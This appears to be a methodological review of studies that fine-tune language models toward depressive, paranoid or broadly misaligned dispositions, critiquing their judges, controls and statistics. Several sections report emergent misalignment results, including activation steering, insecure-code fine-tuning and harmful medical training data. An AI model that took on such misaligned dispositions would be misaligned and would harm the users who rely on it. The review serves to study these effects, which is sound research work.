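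*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why both scores are necessary. Nadaf pushed a model's internal activations towards misalignment with increasing strength. At one strength, 98 percent of the answers were coherent and 45 percent counted as misaligned. At the next strength, only about 5 percent were coherent, and the misalignment rate also fell to about 5 percent. The model had not recovered, since 87 percent of the few coherent answers were misaligned.

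Using this protocol on a depression-trained model would require giving the judge a different scale, such as one for hopelessness or hostile interpretation. A hopeless answer needn't endorse harm, so it could score well on alignment. Researchers would also have to check the judge's ratings on the new scale against people's ratings. The coherence score could stay as it is.

Judges also use fewer distinct scores than a scale of 0 to 100 suggests. Across 2,100 answers from one fine-tuned model, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores. More than four fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30, which lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected which of those two scores the judge gave. Nadaf could not get finer scores from the judge's first-token probabilities, because the judge wrote numbers one digit at a time. A coherence score of 85 would have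 been read as 8, and every answer would have failed the coherence test.

The measured rate also depends on how answers are counted. Nadaf obtained misalignment rates of 45, 50 and 58 percent from the same 700 answers. The lowest rate averages within each prompt first and leaves out answers close to the training topic, while the highest does neither. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same protocol.

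Changing the judge seems to matter less. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on politically slanted answers about economics and had a judge rate the political leaning of its answers on other topics. Three other models then rated the same answers. Their shifts by topic correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original judge's, but the sizes of the shifts agreed less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift to the right after right-leaning training was 0.20 when GPT-4.1 judged and 0.14 when GPT-4o did.

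### Measuring without a judge

Nadaf relied mainly on a measure that uses a judge only to prepare the test. For each prompt q he fixed one misaligned continuation, a⁺, and one aligned continuation, a⁻. He then calculated how probable each model found them, without letting it write anything:

margin = average of [ln P(a⁺ | q) − ln P(a⁻ | q)]

The same idea would work for stems. A researcher could compare two fixed sentences, "I feel like nobody would miss me" and "I feel like calling a friend". Suppose their log probabilities are −14 and −10 in the original model, a margin of −4, and −11 and −10 after training, a margin of −1. The friendly sentence is still more likely, and the trained model might never write the bleak one in a test. But the odds of the bleak sentence relative to the friendly one have risen by a factor of e³, or about 20. The margin also avoids the problem with "nothing but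 joy" because it covers whole sentences.

Each extra token lowers a continuation's probability, so the two continuations should have similar lengths. The margin can also rise because an unrelated change, such as a change in style, has made the friendly sentence less likely, so it helps to report the two probabilities separately. In Nadaf's experiments, the margin rose even after training on insecure code presented as educational material, the usual harmless control for emergent misalignment. A rise alone is therefore weak evidence, and any conclusion has to rest on a comparison with a control model.

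A simpler method is forced choice, in which the model picks one of two written answers by letter and a program counts the letters. Graham and colleagues used 159 such pairs to check their judge's results, and found that fine-tuning had changed the models' preference for whichever option came first. After right-leaning training, reversing the options changed the model's usual choice on 40 percent of the items, up from 18 percent before training. When the right-leaning option always came first, the model's share of left-leaning choices appeared to fall by 38 percentage points. A fall of 27 points remained after averaging over both orders, so nearly a third of the apparent effect came from the order.

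This finding is a concern for Milano and Marocco's design, which trains models to pick options by number. Forced choice is also a poor test of spillover in their models, because it resembles the training format even more closely than a questionnaire does.

### Null tests and known doses

None of these instruments shows by itself how large a reading must be to mean anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows a solution from laboratory measurement. A scale should give the same reading when it weighs the same object twice, and the correct reading for a known weight.

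Kaplan's null test is the equivalent of the first check. Every model answered all the questions twice, and because nothing had changed in between, the true difference was zero. On questions about self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance.

The known weights are training sets with a fixed share of harmful content. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and replaced some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The comparison model received only correct answers to the same questions, so a difference could not come from fine-tuning as such. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the proportion of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 19 points when three quarters of the training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.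 (A second model gave very different results depending on whether it reasoned before answering.)

Kaplan also used the spread of the results to estimate the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, which he put at 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions on a topic, that was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the topic. When he found no change, he reported how large a change the test could have missed.

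His null test needs adapting for next-token probabilities. A model that processes the same stem twice gives practically the same distribution, so the JSD between the two runs would be close to zero and wouldn't measure noise. It would be more useful to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and measure the JSD between them. The JSD can't be negative, so any two models that differ at all produce a positive value. A value such as 0.2 is difficult to judge as large or small without knowing how far apart two equivalent models are. Milano and Marocco's random-choice model helps somewhat, because it shows how far training on patternless digits moves the distribution.

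Researchers could easily vary the share of depressive targets in the training data. They could train one model on depressive targets alone and others on sets in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the targets are adaptive. If gloomy words after "I feel" became steadily more likely as the share of depressive targets rose, it would be harder to attribute the change to an accident of one training run.

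### Counting prompts

A thousand completions of "I feel" give a precise estimate of how a model continues that prompt, but they don't show how it continues "People are". To claim that a model's text has changed in general, researchers need to measure how much the change varies from one prompt to another, which they can only do by using more prompts.

The arithmetic is straightforward. Suppose that the true shift has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between prompts, and that a single measured answer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 50 points. With n prompts and m answers to each, the standard error of the average shift is

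√(10²/n + 50²/(nm))

Ten prompts with 100 answers each give a standard error of 3.5 points. Raising the number of answers to 10,000 per prompt reduces it only to 3.2, whereas using 40 prompts with 100 answers each reduces it to 1.8. Treating the 1,000 answers from the original ten-prompt design as independent would give 1.6 points, less than half the correct value.

Kaplan, Nadaf, and Graham and colleagues all treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions, written by another model, but counted each set of six as one unit because answers to paraphrases resemble each other. In his data, this resemblance made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. He points out that the eight-question test often used for emergent misalignment therefore provides only eight independent units, however many answers a researcher collects.

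Milano and Marocco acknowledge that ten prompts are few, but argue that each comparison provides a "high-dimensional signal" because it covers a whole distribution. A whole distribution does describe the response to each prompt in more detail, but it does not add observations. All the probabilities after "I feel" come from one pass through the network on one prompt, and if "tired" becomes more likely, other words must become less likely. Their confidence intervals correctly use the ten prompts as the unit of analysis.

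Milano and Marocco report p < 0.001 from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which is hard to reconcile with ten prompts. The test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A one-sided test can reach 1/1,024, just under 0.001, but only if all ten differences point the same way. Otherwise, the tests must have compared units smaller than a prompt.

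## How far did the models' text move, and on which prompts?

Milano and Marocco's clearest example is the stem "I feel". These are the most likely next words they quote for the two models:

| Adaptive-choice model | Probability | Depression-trained model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grateful | 0.40 | tired | 0.08 |
| excited | 0.09 | sad | 0.05 |
| good | 0.02 | nothing | 0.04 |

The words differ in the direction the training data would suggest, and the depression-trained model's distribution is much flatter. The three quoted words cover 51 percent of the probability in the adaptive-choice model and 17 percent in the depression-trained one. In 100 random completions from the depression-trained model, about eight would begin with "tired", five with "sad", four with "nothing" and the other 83 with something else. Under greedy decoding, all 100 would begin with "tired", so a single greedy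 sample makes the model's text look gloomier than it usually is.

Some of those 83 completions may be just as bleak ("empty", "lost"), and others may show no mood ("like", "that"). A researcher could find out by listing negative words in advance and adding up their probabilities in each model. A flatter distribution by itself could also be a sign of damage, because a model that has lost some of its ability often spreads its probability more widely. But general damage wouldn't explain why "tired" and "sad" were the most likely completions.

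The quoted numbers also suggest that "grateful" accounts for more of the distance between the two models on this stem than the three gloomy words do. If the table lists each model's three most likely words, "grateful" has a probability of at most 0.04 in the depression-trained model. The drop from 0.40 in the adaptive-choice model then contributes at least 0.085 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The three gloomy words together contribute at most 0.06, even if the adaptive-choice model gave them no probability. The distance may therefore be due in large part to how strongly the adaptive-choice model favours "grateful".

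Milano and Marocco describe the completions of the paranoia-trained models more loosely. They found many negative words, including "death" and "dying" after several stems. They say safety-aligned models usually avoid these two words, but that seems doubtful, since "death" is a natural way to finish "My greatest fear is". Its appearance means little without the original model's probability for the same stem. Neither word expresses suspicion, and "watched" or "followed" after "I feel" would be more specific to paranoia.

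The evidence for suspicious interpretations is stronger. Given ambiguous situations, such as people talking quietly nearby, the paranoia-trained Llama model put 89 percent of its probability on threatening interpretations, compared with 18 percent for the adaptive-choice model. But these prompts are closer to the training data, since the paranoia training was about situations like these, so the model may have generalized only to similar situations.

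### Psychological and factual stems

Milano and Marocco compared ten stems from the Rotter test with ten neutral or factual ones to see whether the shift depended on the topic. The table gives the average distance between each model trained on maladaptive choices and the model trained on adaptive choices, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Training and model | KL, psychological stems | KL, factual stems | JSD, psychological stems | JSD, factual stems |
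|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Llama | 0.88 [0.72, 1.04] | 0.50 [0.25, 0.75] | 0.19 [0.15, 0.23] | 0.13 [0.07, 0.19] |
| Depression, Qwen | 1.10 [0.59, 1.61] | 0.35 [0.19, 0.51] | 0.23 [0.16, 0.30] | 0.10 [0.06, 0.14] |
| Paranoia, Llama | 0.83 [0.55, 1.11] | 0.22 [0.13, 0.31] | 0.18 [0.13, 0.23] | 0.06 [0.03, 0.09] |
| Paranoia, Qwen | 1.44 [0.75, 2.13] | 0.36 [0.22, 0.50] | 0.27 [0.18, 0.36] | 0.11 [0.07, 0.15] |

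The JSD gives a lower and an upper limit on the share of probability that the two models place on different words. With natural logarithms, a JSD of 0.23 corresponds to a share between about 33 and 65 percent, 0.13 to between 19 and 50 percent, and 0.06 to between 9 and 34 percent. By this measure, the two fine-tuned models complete the psychological stems very differently, and their completions of the factual stems also differ noticeably.

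Milano and Marocco take the elevated distances on both kinds of prompt as evidence of a global shift rather than one limited to certain contexts. The distances on factual stems support the view that the two models differ beyond the topics of the training data. But they don't show that the factual completions became gloomier, since a different style or a changed preference between "a" and "the" would also increase the distances.

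The gap between the two columns is also hard to interpret, because factual stems often leave less room for change. Suppose both models complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.98. Even if they disagree completely about the remaining 2 percent, the JSD can't exceed 0.014. "I feel" has dozens of reasonable continuations, so the same amount of disturbance inside the model could produce a much larger divergence. A better control would use neutral stems that are as open-ended as "I feel", such as "On the table there was". If those moved much less, that would be stronger evidence that the shift depends on the topic.

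For depression in Llama, even the size of the gap between psychological and factual stems is uncertain. The two JSD intervals overlap, running from 0.15 to 0.23 for psychological stems and from 0.07 to 0.19 for factual ones. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Calculated from the published intervals, the difference is 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to 0.13 and a p-value of about 0.08. The difference is clearer for paranoia in Llama, at 0.12 with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.18. Both Qwen models also show a clear difference.

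### Checking the statistics

It isn't immediately clear which values Milano and Marocco compared in their Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, but the effect sizes they report help. These are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. For depression, d is 1.28 in Llama and 1.43 in Qwen.

These values can be reconstructed from the table. Each confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, because they used a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. For the KL divergence in the depression-trained Llama model, that gives standard deviations of about 0.22 for the psychological stems and 0.35 for the factual ones. Their pooled value is 0.29, so

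d = (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.29 ≈ 1.3

The same calculation gives 1.4 for Qwen. For paranoia, it gives 2.1 for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, and the study reports 2.05 and 1.57. The effect sizes therefore almost certainly compare the KL divergence on ten psychological stems with that on ten factual stems, counting each stem as one observation.

If the tests used the same data, the reported p-values below 0.001 are too low for an exact two-sided signed-rank test on ten pairs, which can't give a p-value below about 0.002. In SciPy, a widely used statistics library, the signed-rank test is exact and two-sided by default for samples this small. The usual normal approximation wouldn't produce the reported values either, because its minimum for ten pairs is about 0.005.

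The test also requires pairs, and psychological stems such as "I feel" aren't paired with particular factual stems. Milano and Marocco may simply have used Wilcoxon's other test, the rank-sum test, which compares two independent groups. With ten stems in each group, its p-value can fall far below 0.001, but only if nearly every psychological stem moved more than nearly every factual one. The averages and standard deviations for depression make that rather unlikely.

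A Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, needs only the published averages and intervals. For the KL divergences, it gives p-values of about 0.01 for depression in both models, 0.006 for paranoia in Qwen and 0.0007 for paranoia in Llama. By this measure, the models' text did move further on the psychological stems. The evidence is decent but mostly weaker than the study reports.

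Milano and Marocco's t-intervals are a reasonable choice, and are about 15 percent wider than intervals based on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that normal intervals are usually too narrow in small tests of language models. In their simulations of right-or-wrong questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 questions. But t-intervals still rely on the data being roughly symmetric, and KL divergences often have a long upper tail. The interval for paranoia in Qwen, from 0.75 to 2.13, suggests that the divergence varied a lot between stems, and one or two stems may have raised the average considerably. Publishing the ten values would make this easy to check.

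The intervals describe variation between stems for one particular pair of fine-tuned models, not variation between repeated training runs, which is a further source of uncertainty. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only. By that standard, the agreement between Llama and Qwen is encouraging, but it can't establish how language models in general respond to this training.

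Lin also recommends analysing paired differences when several models receive the same items. Here, that would mean measuring the probability of negative words after each stem in both the original and the depression-trained model, then testing the ten differences. The signed-rank test would fit this design, which would address the main question more directly than comparing two sets of stems.

### The missing distance from the original model

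All the distances in the table are between two fine-tuned models, not between a fine-tuned model and the original. Two small shifts in opposite directions can produce a large JSD between the models, because JSD values don't add up like ordinary distances, though their square roots behave more like them. So a JSD of 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean that either model moved far from the original.

Suppose the original model's next word after a stem is equally likely to be cheerful or gloomy, with only one word of each kind:

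| Model | Cheerful word | Gloomy word | JSD from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Adaptive-choice | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Depression-trained | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The JSD between the two fine-tuned models is 0.24, about four times either model's distance from the original. A gap of the size Milano and Marocco report for Qwen could therefore come equally from both kinds of training or almost entirely from one.

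Their later comparison of five Qwen models nearly provides the missing number, listing a JSD of 0.06 for the adaptive-choice model on the Rotter stems. If that is its distance from the original model, training on healthy choices changed its text only modestly. But the comparison also lists 0.23 for the depression-trained model and 0.27 for the paranoia-trained model, with intervals identical to those in the main results, where the reference was the adaptive-choice model. Since a model can't differ from itself, either the reference changed between rows or the 0.06 is the distance between two separate runs of adaptive training. In the second case, it would be a useful estimate of noise but wouldn't measure how far either model had moved from the original.

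The choice of comparison model can change a study's conclusion. In Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment, which used the same Qwen model, the original model gave no misaligned answers out of 400. After training on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the run. Training on the same code presented as educational material produced rates between 4.5 and 8.0 percent. This control with harmless intent was at least as misaligned, so the judged answers provided no evidence that bad intent in the data caused the misalignment. A comparison with the original model alone would have made the increase look like an effect of the insecure code.

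Milano and Marocco's distances have the opposite gap, because they include a fine-tuned control but not the original models. Milano and Marocco already had the original models' weights, so measuring those models' distributions after the same twenty stems would have taken almost no extra work.

### Training compared with an instruction to act

Milano and Marocco also compared fine-tuning with ordinary role-play. When they told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid", it mixed its performance with refusals and reminders that it was an AI and wasn't experiencing paranoia. It often ended its answers by urging the user to seek professional help. The paranoia-trained model gave no such disclaimers. Asked whether it believed people were trying to harm it, it wrote about a boss giving it the silent treatment and friends spreading rumours.

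That answer is the most striking sign of spillover in free text. The question was close to the subject of the training, but training had rewarded the model only for printing a digit. Here the model wrote a detailed account of suspicions that the question hadn't mentioned. Milano and Marocco conclude that the pathology was the model's "default response pattern" rather than a performance.

They support this comparison with examples but don't report how often each model added a disclaimer or over how many questions. Even a small count would help. If none of 20 answers from the trained model contained a disclaimer, a Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, would put the true rate between 0 and about 16 percent. A normal interval would have zero width, wrongly suggesting certainty. Without counts, the examples illustrate a difference between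 training and prompting but can't show how large or reliable it is.

A simpler possible explanation for the missing disclaimers is that fine-tuning on thousands of short answers weakens a model's tendency to add notes and warnings, whatever the answers contain. Milano and Marocco could test this by asking the adaptive-choice and random-choice models to act paranoid and counting their disclaimers. If those models also left out disclaimers, the depressive or suspicious content of the training would not be the reason.

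The instruction was also weak, because "Act paranoid" doesn't specify whether the user wants a convincing character or an explanation of paranoia. A fairer test would describe a person and a situation and tell the model to stay in character without adding notes. Better instructions might not remove the whole difference, since safety training can make dark characters harder to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training made models' portrayals of morally ambiguous and villainous fictional characters less convincing. Those characters were deceitful, selfish or cruel rather than ill, so the finding is only a partial guide to how a model plays a frightened person.

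Prompted models can also exaggerate symptoms. When *The Average Patient* told 17 models that they were mildly depressed, their median total on the PHQ-9 was 12, although the mild range ends at 9. The same paper compared models with students told to feign an injury for money. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, those students answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total score. For every model playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37. A prompted model can therefore exaggerate an illness on a questionnaire but soften it in conversation by adding a disclaimer.

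In long conversations, models playing depressed patients also move past their problems sooner than real patients do. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) ran seven language models in two systems that prompt a model to play a depressed patient, and compared the results with conversations involving human patients. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the human patients' messages showed the person still stuck on the problem, with little reflection on it. The simulated patients had mostly left that stage by about the third turn, and their positive messages were becoming more common by the fourth. They also wrote much longer messages than the human patients. The choice of prompting system mattered more than the size of the model, which is another reason not to judge role-play by a single short instruction.

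Milano and Marocco's contrast between a performance and a default would be more informative if they had followed both models through such a conversation. The prompted patient might cheer up after three turns while the trained one doesn't, and disclaimers can't capture that difference.

### Eeyore: training on the language itself

An earlier project, *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, early 2025), compared training with prompting more systematically, though to answer a different question. The researchers built a model to play depressed clients so that counsellors could practise. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,042 conversations from online forums, counselling videos and other public sources. Each conversation had a profile of the client's symptoms, habits of thought and circumstances. The model received the profile and the other person's messages as context, and the loss was computed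 only on the client's words.

They then refined the model by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The first round used 1,933 pairs of answers generated by the model. To make the contrast clear, they produced the rejected answers from profiles with 30 percent of the details altered. The second round used 250 choices by mental health professionals.

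For the test, 15 counsellors and advanced psychology students talked to Eeyore and to two systems that prompted GPT-4o to play the same client. The clients came from 12 profiles that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training. Eeyore received the highest average rating on all five scales, including the realism of its wording and its emotional expression. Its advantage was largest for avoiding the long, polished answers typical of AI and for expressing emotion subtly. Some differences were not statistically significant. Each participant rated all three systems, so the ratings in this study were paired, as the signed-rank test requires.

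An automatic interviewer scored the three systems almost equally on how well their answers matched the assigned symptom severity. On a five-point scale, Eeyore got 4.29 and the two prompted systems got 4.22 and 4.28. Liu and colleagues concluded that the interviewer was not sensitive enough to replace expert raters.

Eeyore is good evidence that a small trained model could produce more convincing depressed speech than a prompted 2024 version of GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence that training works better than prompting in general, because the systems differed in both underlying model and method. Liu and colleagues didn't prompt the untrained Llama model with the same profiles or test the stages of training separately. Eeyore also still depended on a prompt, which contained the profile of the person it was to play.

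The more important difference from Milano and Marocco's experiment is the training target. Eeyore was trained on the sentences of distressed people, which directly rewarded it for writing words such as "tired" in suitable contexts, so its depressed language is the intended result rather than spillover. Milano and Marocco's models were trained on choices and never received that reward. Testing a version of Eeyore without a profile on "I feel" and on factual stems could show whether training on depressed speech shifts a model's ordinary text more than training on depressed choices does.

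## Is the shift specific to depression or paranoia, or is it general negativity?

A model that continues "I feel" with "tired" may have learned something specific to depression, or it may have learned to prefer negative words in general, in which case any gloomy training data would have had the same effect. To tell these apart, Milano and Marocco compared five Qwen models, including the controls trained on random digits and on generic negative responses. They gave all five the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) and the Green et al. Paranoid Thoughts Scale (GPTS), a questionnaire about suspicion and persecution. They also compared the shift in each model's next-token distribution on the Rotter stems.

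| Qwen model | BDI | GPTS | JSD on Rotter stems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-choice | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Depression-trained | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.96) | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.33) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) |
| Paranoia-trained | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.96) | 0.27 (0.18 to 0.36) |
| Random-choice | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.41) | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) |
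| Generic-negative | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.95) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.80) | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) |

The questionnaire scores run from 0 to 1 and are the share of the probability on valid answers that falls on severe or paranoid ones. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

### Distances in open text

Only the last column measures open-ended text, and there generic negative training moved the model almost as far as depressive training did, with a JSD of 0.20 against 0.23. The difference of 0.03 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.06 to 0.12, calculated from the published intervals. Cohen's d is only about 0.3, but Milano and Marocco report a large effect for this comparison without saying which pairs of models they tested. A paired analysis would be more precise because all the models completed the same ten stems, but it requires the values for each stem.

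The random-choice model, trained on digits with no pattern to learn, reached 0.15, about two thirds of the depression model's figure. The difference between the two models is 0.08, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.15, which barely excludes zero.

Milano and Marocco don't say what these distances are measured against. If the reference is the adaptive-choice model, as in the main results, the random-choice model's distance of 0.15 has two possible causes. Training on random digits may have changed its text, or its text may have stayed close to the original model's while adaptive training moved the reference model's text towards words such as "grateful".

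A JSD also has no direction, so two models at similar distances from a reference can be close together or far apart. The square root of the JSD obeys the triangle inequality, which sets limits on the distance between them. For a stem on which the depression-trained model is at 0.23 and the paranoia-trained model at 0.27 from the same reference, the JSD between the two could be anything from about 0.002, where they write nearly the same words, to the maximum of 0.693, where they share none. Measuring the JSD between them would have answered the question without further training.

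The published distances don't show whether the shift in open text is specific or general. Comparing which words become more likely after each kind of training would help more. If the effects are specific, depressive training should mostly raise the probability of words for low mood ("tired", "worthless"), and paranoid training should mostly raise the probability of words for suspicion ("watched", "betrayed").

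### Opposite patterns on the questionnaires

The questionnaires separate the models much more clearly. The depression-trained model scored 0.88 on the BDI and 0.26 on the GPTS, while the paranoia-trained model scored 0.23 and 0.92. It helps to split each pair of scores into an average, as a rough measure of general negativity, and a difference, as a rough measure of specificity:

| Qwen model | Average of BDI and GPTS | BDI minus GPTS |
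|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-choice | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Random-choice | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Generic-negative | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Depression-trained | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Paranoia-trained | 0.58 | −0.69 |

Training that only made a model more negative would raise the average of the two questionnaire scores and leave the difference between them near zero. The generic-negative control comes fairly close to that. The depression-trained and paranoia-trained models have lower averages than this control and large differences in opposite directions, which general negativity can't explain. The two questionnaires have no common unit, so the control's small difference of 0.16 may just mean that BDI scores are easier to raise.

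The evidence that the depression-trained model's shift is specific to depression comes entirely from the paranoia questionnaire, where the generic-negative model gave many paranoid answers and the depression-trained model gave few. On the BDI, the depression-trained model (0.88) and the generic-negative model (0.82) scored almost the same. A researcher who had used only the BDI would have concluded that any negative training produces "depression".

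Milano and Marocco write that their models generalise "without leaking into unrelated symptom clusters", but their table shows a small rise in the untrained symptom. The depression-trained model scored 0.26 on the GPTS, against 0.15 for the adaptive-choice model, and the paranoia-trained model scored 0.23 on the BDI, against 0.13. However, both scores are below the random-choice model's (0.36 and 0.32).

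The random-choice scores are easy to misread as mild symptoms. If two of the four BDI answers count as severe, a model that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.5. The paranoia items were a forced choice between two options, so equal probabilities also give a score of 0.5 there. Training on random digits pushes a model towards equal probabilities, which alone would raise a low score towards 0.5. A rise from 0.15 to 0.26 may therefore reflect slightly less decisive answers rather than paranoia mixed in with the depression.

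### Anxiety and the symptom profiles

Milano and Marocco also profiled each model's symptoms, adding anxiety scores from the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS). The depression-trained model scored above 0.95 for depression, 0.80 for anxiety and 0.15 for paranoia. The paranoia-trained model scored above 0.90 for paranoia and 0.20 for depression, and the paper describes its anxiety only as moderate.

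These profiles don't quite agree with the table. The depression-trained model's paranoia score of 0.15 is outside the table's interval of 0.19 to 0.33 and equals the adaptive-choice model's score. The profile therefore suggests no increase in paranoia, while the table shows a small one. The profiles may describe the Llama models or a different training run, but the study includes no explanation. The table is the safer source because it includes intervals and the model's name.

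The anxiety result fits poorly with the claim of distinct profiles. Milano and Marocco call the anxiety score of 0.80 moderate, but it is nearly as high as the same model's BDI score in the table, and no training scenario targeted anxiety. Anxiety often accompanies depression in people, so the model may have learned the association from ordinary text in pretraining. General negativity would produce the same score. The random-choice and generic-negative models could help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison of controls doesn't include DASS scores. If the generic-negative model also scored about 0.80, the anxiety result would not be evidence of a shift specific to depression.

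Every item on the DASS describes a problem, and respondents rate how much it applies to them. A model could therefore also score high on every part of it just by tending to agree with any statement. Adding statements about feeling calm or well would reveal this tendency.

### Four digits in training, four digits in the test

In both the training and the BDI, the model picks one of four options by printing a digit. A high BDI score could therefore reflect only near transfer.

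The models must be distinguishing sad content from suspicious content, which answers the crudest form of the objection, that they pick the worst option whatever it says. Such a habit would raise both the depression and paranoia scores in both models. But the paranoia-trained model gave the severe options among the BDI's sad statements only 23 percent of the probability, even with the same kind of digits as in its training.

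That reply does not rule out a subtler kind of near transfer. The depression-trained model may have learned to pick options that express fatigue and self-blame, and the paranoia-trained model to pick options that express hostile intent. The BDI consists of statements about low mood and related symptoms, and the GPTS of statements about other people's intentions. Each model would then encounter many matching statements in one questionnaire and few in the other. This would produce the whole pattern in the table, including its specificity, even if the training had no effect on open-ended text.

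A fairer test would put the different kinds of negative option in competition. A new scenario might say that a friend hasn't answered a message for two days, and offer these responses:

> 1. They're probably busy. I'll try again at the weekend.
> 2. I must have bored them last time.
> 3. They're hiding something from me.
> 4. How rude. I'm not inviting them again.

If the effect is specific, the depression-trained model would choose the second response and the paranoia-trained model would choose the third. A model that had become generally negative would spread its choices over the last three. Asking each model to write what it would think in this situation, without the options, would then show whether the distinction carries over into text. People who don't know which model wrote which answer could sort the answers into the four kinds.

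The paranoia-trained model's low BDI score also doesn't rule out that the depression-trained model simply tends to pick high numbers, because the two were trained on different datasets. If the maladaptive options happened to be listed later in the depression data than in the paranoia data, only the depression-trained model would learn that tendency.

The paranoia test is a little further from the training in form, with two options apparently labelled A and B, but closer in content. Llama's readings of ambiguous events were threatening 89 percent of the time after paranoia training and 18 percent after adaptive training, close to Qwen's GPTS scores of 0.92 and 0.15. Two model families therefore learned the distinction about equally well. But Milano and Marocco give no figure for a depression-trained Llama model reading the same events, and a test of specificity needs that comparison.

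### Extreme answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model's ratings more extreme. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral judgments as 100 different characters, rating each item from 0 to 5. They compared each original model with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code.

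They repeated the test on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire. The share of answers at the ends of the scale was 30 percent before training, 60 percent after insecure code and 27 percent after secure code. Harmful training made the answers more extreme on both questionnaires, but harmless training did so on only one. The model could still follow instructions about numbers after training. When asked to look up values in a small table and reply with one digit, all three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300.

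A similar effect could exaggerate Milano and Marocco's scores. Imagine that fine-tuning multiplies the logarithm of a model's odds by a factor k:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = k · ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of a severe answer before the answers become more extreme, and p′ is the probability afterwards. With k = 4, a probability of 0.60 on one questionnaire becomes 0.84, and a probability of 0.40 on another becomes 0.16. A modest difference between the two questionnaires then looks like a nearly complete separation, about as large as the one in the table. The scores of 0.88 and 0.92 are therefore weak evidence about how strong the learned tendency is.

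But this process only strengthens an existing lean, raising 0.60 and lowering 0.40. It can't explain why one model leans towards the severe BDI statements and the other towards the paranoid ones, or why the random-choice model's scores are nearer the middle than the adaptive-choice model's. The comparison is also limited because Costa and Vicente trained their models on code and tested them in assigned roles.

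They think harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Outside the role-play, most of their models trained on insecure code rated all kinds of moral concern highly, with less difference between the kinds. Milano and Marocco's models, by contrast, showed a sharp difference between two questionnaires. The published score adds the probabilities of BDI answers "3" and "4" together, so checking whether these models' answers also became extreme would require the separate probabilities of all four answers.

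### Controls that share the same prompts

The generic-negative control is the most informative of the five models for this question, but its usefulness depends on how closely its training data resembled the depression data. The best evidence on matched controls comes from the emergent misalignment benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, which covers 13 harmful training sets. For 12 of them, the control model learned from the same prompts with good answers instead of harmful ones. The researchers trained eight models on every set and its control, then measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour.

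They expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for a behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20 to 40 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.25. Harmful training produced an average shift of 0.233, while the controls averaged −0.023, a slight improvement. The topics and prompt format were the same in both, so the harmful answers caused the change.

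One of the 104 control models, a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code, shifted by 0.275, more than the average for harmful training. No other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control in the main comparison that doesn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues treat this shift as a possible effect of training on code in general. The other seven models trained on secure code showed nothing similar, but this one case illustrates how a control with different prompts can be misleading.

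A matched generic-negative control would keep the scenarios and healthy options from the depression data and replace only the depressive options with equally unpleasant ones, such as rude or careless choices. People could rate both sets for unpleasantness before training to check that they match. Any remaining difference after "I feel" would then come from the depressive content. It is unclear how close Milano and Marocco's control came to this. A mixture of guilt and mistrust in its responses could explain its high scores on both questionnaires.

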